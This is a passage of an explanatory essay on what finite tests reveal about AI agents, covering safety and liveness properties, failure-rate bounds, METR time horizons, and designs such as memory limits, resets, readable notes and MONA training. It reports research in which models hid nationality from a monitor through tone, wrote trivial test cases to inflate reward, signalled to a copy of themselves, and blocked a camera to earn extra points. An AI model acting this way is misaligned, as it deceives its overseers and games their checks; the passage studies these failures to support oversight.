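Only internal evidence can distinguish two procedures that lead to the same actions. Testing the Sokoban network on more puzzles would not have shown whether it drew paths across its board or relied on a large enough lookup table. Akam and colleagues likewise suggest using recordings of brain activity when choices alone can't distinguish a planner from an agent with stored responses.

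Decoding information from a network isn't enough to show that the network uses it in the way an observer expects. Vafa and colleagues could read the current intersection from the shortest-path network 91% of the time, yet that network passed the compression test only 10% of the time. Daw and colleagues' brain scans have the same limitation. They show that a signal varies with the planner's values but not what would happen if someone changed it, whereas Bush and colleagues could change the signal and watch the moves.

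But only behaviour shows directly how well the parts work together in a new situation. Someone who found the taxi network's map first might have wrongly expected the network to handle long routes. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such failures in chess-trained networks by constructing legal games designed to provoke an illegal move. They found failures in every network, although some kinds of training made them much rarer. This search doesn't require knowing how a network represents the board, whereas Bush and colleagues had to guess what form a plan might take and could have missed a plan that took another.

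An observer can also use internal evidence to learn about steps that a run never reaches. If a Sokoban run stops after four moves, the player may not have touched a box, so its behaviour doesn't show where the boxes would have gone. The decoded arrows already show the route it plans for each box, although it may still change its plan.

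## What finite tests can establish, and how design can help

Researchers could read the Sokoban network's plans because they had access to its internal values and a good guess about what a plan would look like. Testers often have neither. They have a limited number of finite runs and want to know which claims about the agent those runs can support.

### Claims with a deadline

Suppose a cleaning robot should never enter the server room and should eventually return to its charger. One run in which it enters the server room refutes the claim that it never does, whatever it does afterwards. But no finite run can refute the claim that it eventually returns. If the robot is still out after a thousand steps, it may return later.

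"It never enters the server room" is a safety property, and "it eventually returns" is a liveness property. If an infinite run violates a safety property, some finite part of the run already contains the violation, and no continuation can undo it. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a formal definition of liveness. In the notation of *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019), L is a liveness property if every finite sequence of events σ has an infinite continuation ρ such that the whole run σρ satisfies L, so whatever the robot has done so far, it can still satisfy a liveness property.

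Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, in "the robot stays out of the server room until it has charged, and it does charge", the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. A finite run can show that the robot entered before charging, but not that it will never charge.

A deadline turns the promise into a safety property. If the robot must return within 200 steps, any run that breaks the rule has done so by step 200. Test runs must last at least that long, since a robot still out after 100 steps hasn't yet missed the deadline. The deadline is also stricter than the original promise, because a robot that always returns at step 201 satisfies the promise but misses the deadline.

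Some claims, such as "the robot's choice at the fork doesn't depend on the arrow", are about how runs compare. This one is about pairs of runs that differ only in the arrow, so no single run can refute it. If the robot is deterministic and the tester can reset it, one such pair with different choices refutes the claim. If the robot acts at random, the tester has to compare how often it makes each choice as the arrow varies.

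### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose the robot stays out of the server room in every one of N test runs. If it enters with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^N. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which is close to 3/N for large N because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after N clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N per run. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley's 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

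With N = 300, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. A robot with a 1% chance of failing each run would have a 4.9% chance of completing all 300 without a failure.

The bound applies to runs like the ones in the test. If the robot is deterministic, replaying the same inputs 300 times counts as one run. If the tester chooses inputs at random, the bound limits how often random inputs cause a failure. One particular input may still cause a failure every time, as the password agent shows.

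It also applies only to runs of the same length as the tests. Suppose each test run lasted 100 steps, but the robot will work in runs of 1,000 steps. A robot that counts to 100 and then heads for the server room passes all 300 tests and fails every 1,000-step run. Without further assumptions, the 300 passed tests are therefore compatible with any failure rate from 0 to 100% in the longer runs.

The tester could assume that each stretch of 100 steps carries the same risk as a short run, whatever happened earlier. The robot then gets through ten stretches with probability (1 − p)^10, and the upper bound on the risk for a long run is 1 − 0.05^(10/300), or 9.5%. The tester could avoid this assumption by testing 300 long runs. If all were clean, the bound would again be 1%, but the test would take 300,000 steps instead of 30,000.

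In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that using a cautious upper bound in place of a best estimate can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a tester must choose between an old robot known to fail in 3% of runs and a new one with 50 clean runs. The new robot's upper bound is about 6%, so a tester who treats that as its failure rate will keep the old one. But if every failure rate was equally plausible before the test, the new robot's expected failure rate is 1/52, or about 1.9%, which is lower than the old robot's.

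Winkler and colleagues recommend Bayesian estimates that draw on whatever else the tester knows, because priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 300 clean runs, the uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.33%, while Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives 0.17%. Neither prior helps with longer runs unless the tester has a model of how the risk changes over time.

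### Predicting choices in a new environment

Bellot and colleagues derive bounds on an agent's choices in new environments by assuming that the agent has a causal model of its environment and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer knows these effects exactly, but many causal models may fit them, so the observer can rule out a decision only if some other decision is better in every model that fits.

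In their worked case, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Blood pressure can be at one of two levels. The training data look like this:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 60% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Level 1 | 40% | 1 in 2 | All |

Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. Among the 40% who were already at that level, B still cures everyone and A cures half, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B's overall advantage in cure rate. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond at level 1. The agent might believe B would cure all of them and A none, or the reverse. In its model, B's overall advantage could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

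The range includes zero, so the observer can't tell which treatment the agent will choose. Bellot and colleagues give two models that match the training data perfectly. With the new drug, the first predicts recovery for 80% of patients on B and 20% on A, while the second predicts 40% on B and 80% on A.

More overlap between the old and new situations would make the agent predictable. If 90% of patients in training had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates, B's known advantage would be 0.45 and the unknown part could change it by at most 0.1. B would be better by at least 0.35 in every model that fits, so the agent would have to choose it. An agent grounded in several environments can also be more predictable, because fewer models fit all of them.

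The limits widen if the assumptions are only approximately true. When Bellot and colleagues let the agent's probabilities differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the limits became −0.55 and 0.88. They also considered an agent whose own concept of recovery applies to at least 90% of the patients who really recover. Judged by that concept, B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the agent learns that something will change but not how, its behaviour in the old environment rules out nothing.

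Some of the agent's beliefs remain hidden even in the old environment. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if the agent believes that a person's expected outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. If the average outcome in one group is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent might believe that its members would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 in the other group. The difference could be zero or as large as 0.6, so behaviour can never show that the agent believes its decision is unfair, or that it believes its decision is nearly fair.

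These are all worst-case limits. An observer who knows more about which causes affect both blood pressure and recovery can rule out some of the models and narrow the range. A run ten times longer than any in the tests is much like the second drug because it can put the agent in situations for which the observer has no data.

### METR's longest tasks

The lack of long tests is already a practical problem for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is another sense of "horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

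METR fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. The horizon for a success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β) (METR, 2026). If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 4 hours and the 99% horizon is about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them accurately would require many more tasks.

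In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder reported that month that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Even if a model succeeded at all five, and we treated them as a random sample of such tasks, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 45%.

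The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. After METR enlarged its suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five had measured human completion times (METR, 2026). Running each task several times doesn't make up for having few tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so repeated runs of one task are weak evidence of how it will do on another.

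*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time humans need. It hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under different treatments of the human times. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3.

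METR published an update on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, and the week-long horizon is not a success rate for week-long work in general.

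The kind of task can matter as much as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its research tasks that take people two to four hours, and at 35% of those that take four to eight. Success varied by activity, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a horizon measured on them may not hold for work that lacks either.

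### Limiting what the agent can store

Longer tests take more resources, and an observer often can't justify the assumptions that would make short tests enough. A designer can sometimes build the agent so that such an assumption is true.

A hard limit on stored state is the most direct example. A deterministic agent with ten bits of memory has at most 1,024 states, so by the 2n − 1 rule, its behaviour over 2,047 steps determines everything it will do later. With twenty bits, the run must last about two million steps.

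The drawback of limiting an agent's memory is that the agent can't do anything that requires more. With ten bits, for example, it can't remember three arbitrary letters. The limit also has to cover everything the agent can write to and read back, since an agent that can make chalk marks or save files has more memory than its hardware alone provides. Even if each run is long enough, testing may still take too many runs, because a small agent can hide behaviour that appears only after it receives a password.

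Such a limit is realistic for a lift or a simple controller. A language model can receive so many different inputs that exhaustive testing is impossible even when their length is limited. For language models, a designer has to settle for something that makes the agent easier to observe without fixing its whole behaviour.

### Resetting between episodes

Designers can divide a long job into short episodes and return the agent to its starting state after each. If the cleaning robot resets every 100 steps, it can't count to 1,000 or carry out a plan that depends on remembering an earlier episode. A 100-step test then lasts as long as an episode in actual use.

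The bound of 9.5% for ten stretches depends on the assumption that each stretch of a long run carries the same risk, and resets make that assumption more reasonable. But resetting the robot doesn't reset the building. Suppose the robot pushes a chair one metre towards the door whenever it sees the chair. Although the robot remembers nothing, the chair may block the door after ten episodes. Tests that always start with the chair in its usual place would miss this, so some should start from the situations left by earlier episodes.

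The agent also loses useful information at every reset, so it has to inspect the same rooms again and can't learn from mistakes it made before the reset. If the designer lets it save notes to avoid this, the notes restore the link between episodes that the reset was meant to cut.

### Keeping memory in readable records

A designer can allow such notes but require the agent to keep them where people can read and edit them. An observer could then change a note and see whether the agent's next action changes, just as false answers reveal where the parity agent keeps its memory. If the agent has no other memory between steps, the notes contain everything it carries forward, though people may not understand them.

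In *MONA*, for example, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to handle loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewriting. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

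With ordinary training, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's income as giving "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but for an English applicant with the same finances it stressed how little money was left over. The monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person reading one summary at a time could easily have found nothing wrong. The researchers exposed this by changing only the nationality in the original applications, which sharply reduced the model's score.

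The record is also less informative if the agent can do most of its work without it. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that when models such as GPT-5.5 had to respond at once, they could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people about three minutes. A later post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for that model, although the model nearly exhausted the available tests. The earlier study's median prediction had been about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

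An agent with this ability may do substantial reasoning between two entries in its record. Requiring more frequent entries would expose more of the steps but slow the agent down. Evidence from the agent's internals could help check whether the written record matches what it computes.

### Fixing when the agent stops

If the agent really stops at step T, tests of length T cover whole runs. The counter that answers 1 at the eleventh tick is harmless if the agent always stops after ten. Any promise to do something eventually must also be kept by step T. If the test situations are like those in actual use, 300 runs without a failure put the same 1% bound on the failure rate in use.

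A fixed stopping time makes the agent more predictable but doesn't show how it works, because a complete lookup table could still produce the same behaviour as a planner.

Limiting the length of runs prevents the agent from finishing longer jobs. The agent may also behave differently just before the end, like the one-legged robot that threw itself forward when its input showed that time was running out. The tests must therefore include the final steps and give the agent the same information about the time as it will have in use. A secret or random stopping time would make it harder for the agent to exploit the last step, but if run length has no upper limit, some runs will be longer than any test.

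An agent's effects can continue after it stops. A robot might leave a tap running, and a software agent might schedule a program for the following week. To rule out such effects, a tester has to check the state of the world after each run, and may have to keep watching it after the agent stops.

### Training on short-term outcomes

The designer can also influence how far ahead training rewards the agent for looking. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions, and ordinarily favours the action that leads to the highest discounted total of immediate and later rewards. This gives the agent a reason to sacrifice reward now for more later. It also creates an incentive for multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want.

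MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later rewards from this calculation. At each step, it trains the agent to maximise

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its actual results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent acting under this objective has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent does. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the current action.

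In their first experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the test cases from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code was also scored from 0 to 1, based on how many of the test cases it passed. Both kinds of training used the same scores, and the researchers repeated each with ten random seeds.

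Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial test cases, which bad code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, unseen tests. With MONA, the score for the code no longer affected how the model learned to write test cases. The measured reward was lower, but the code did better on the unseen tests.

The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at these problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They think this prompt affected what the model explored during training.

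In the loan experiment, which used five random seeds, the model trained with MONA didn't pass on the applicant's nationality. Changing the nationality left its score about the same. It did roughly as well as a model can without that information, while the ordinary model did better by using it.

The third experiment covered longer runs. An agent in a small grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point for doing so and lost 0.01 points at every step. A camera pointed at the hole ended the run when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box first, the agent could push both boxes in and earn 2 points. The extra point outweighed the step penalty as long as this route took fewer than 100 extra steps.

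Farquhar and colleagues calculated policies for agents that looked different numbers of steps ahead. With accurate approval, the agent that optimised only its next step pushed in one box as intended, while agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with very noisy approval, there was an intermediate distance at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera.

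Knowing how an agent was trained helps an observer explain a sequence of actions that pays off only much later. If the agent was trained with MONA, the training rewarded each action because it looked good at the time, not because the whole sequence worked. The agent's success is then weaker evidence that it has a world model, since it may only need to rank its immediate options, as with next-step goals.

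MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the code could check for each expected test case and print the stored answer. MONA also fails if the overseer's approval depends on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on decisions by a fixed copy of the model, and the model being trained learned to signal the nationality to that copy.

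Training an agent with MONA reduces its performance, because the agent can't easily learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such an agent could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

### Short training and long runs

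Rewarding an agent only for its next step doesn't limit how long its behaviour remains coherent. A robot that earns approval for every step towards its charger can learn to choose each step separately and still cross a building a thousand steps wide. Farquhar and colleagues make the same point about language models, which learn to predict one token at a time yet produce coherent paragraphs.

Short training episodes don't impose a limit either. If every episode lasts ten steps, the agent that always answers 0 and the counter that switches to 1 at the eleventh tick earn the same reward, so which one emerges depends on the learning method and on what the agent was like before training. An agent may also have habits or aims from earlier training that the short episodes never bring out. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with such a "character" might pursue reward hacks that MONA doesn't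 encourage.

If a designer trains an agent on ten-step runs and wants that limit to hold in use, the designer has to stop or reset the agent after ten steps there too. If the agent will run for a thousand steps, some of the tests have to run that long.
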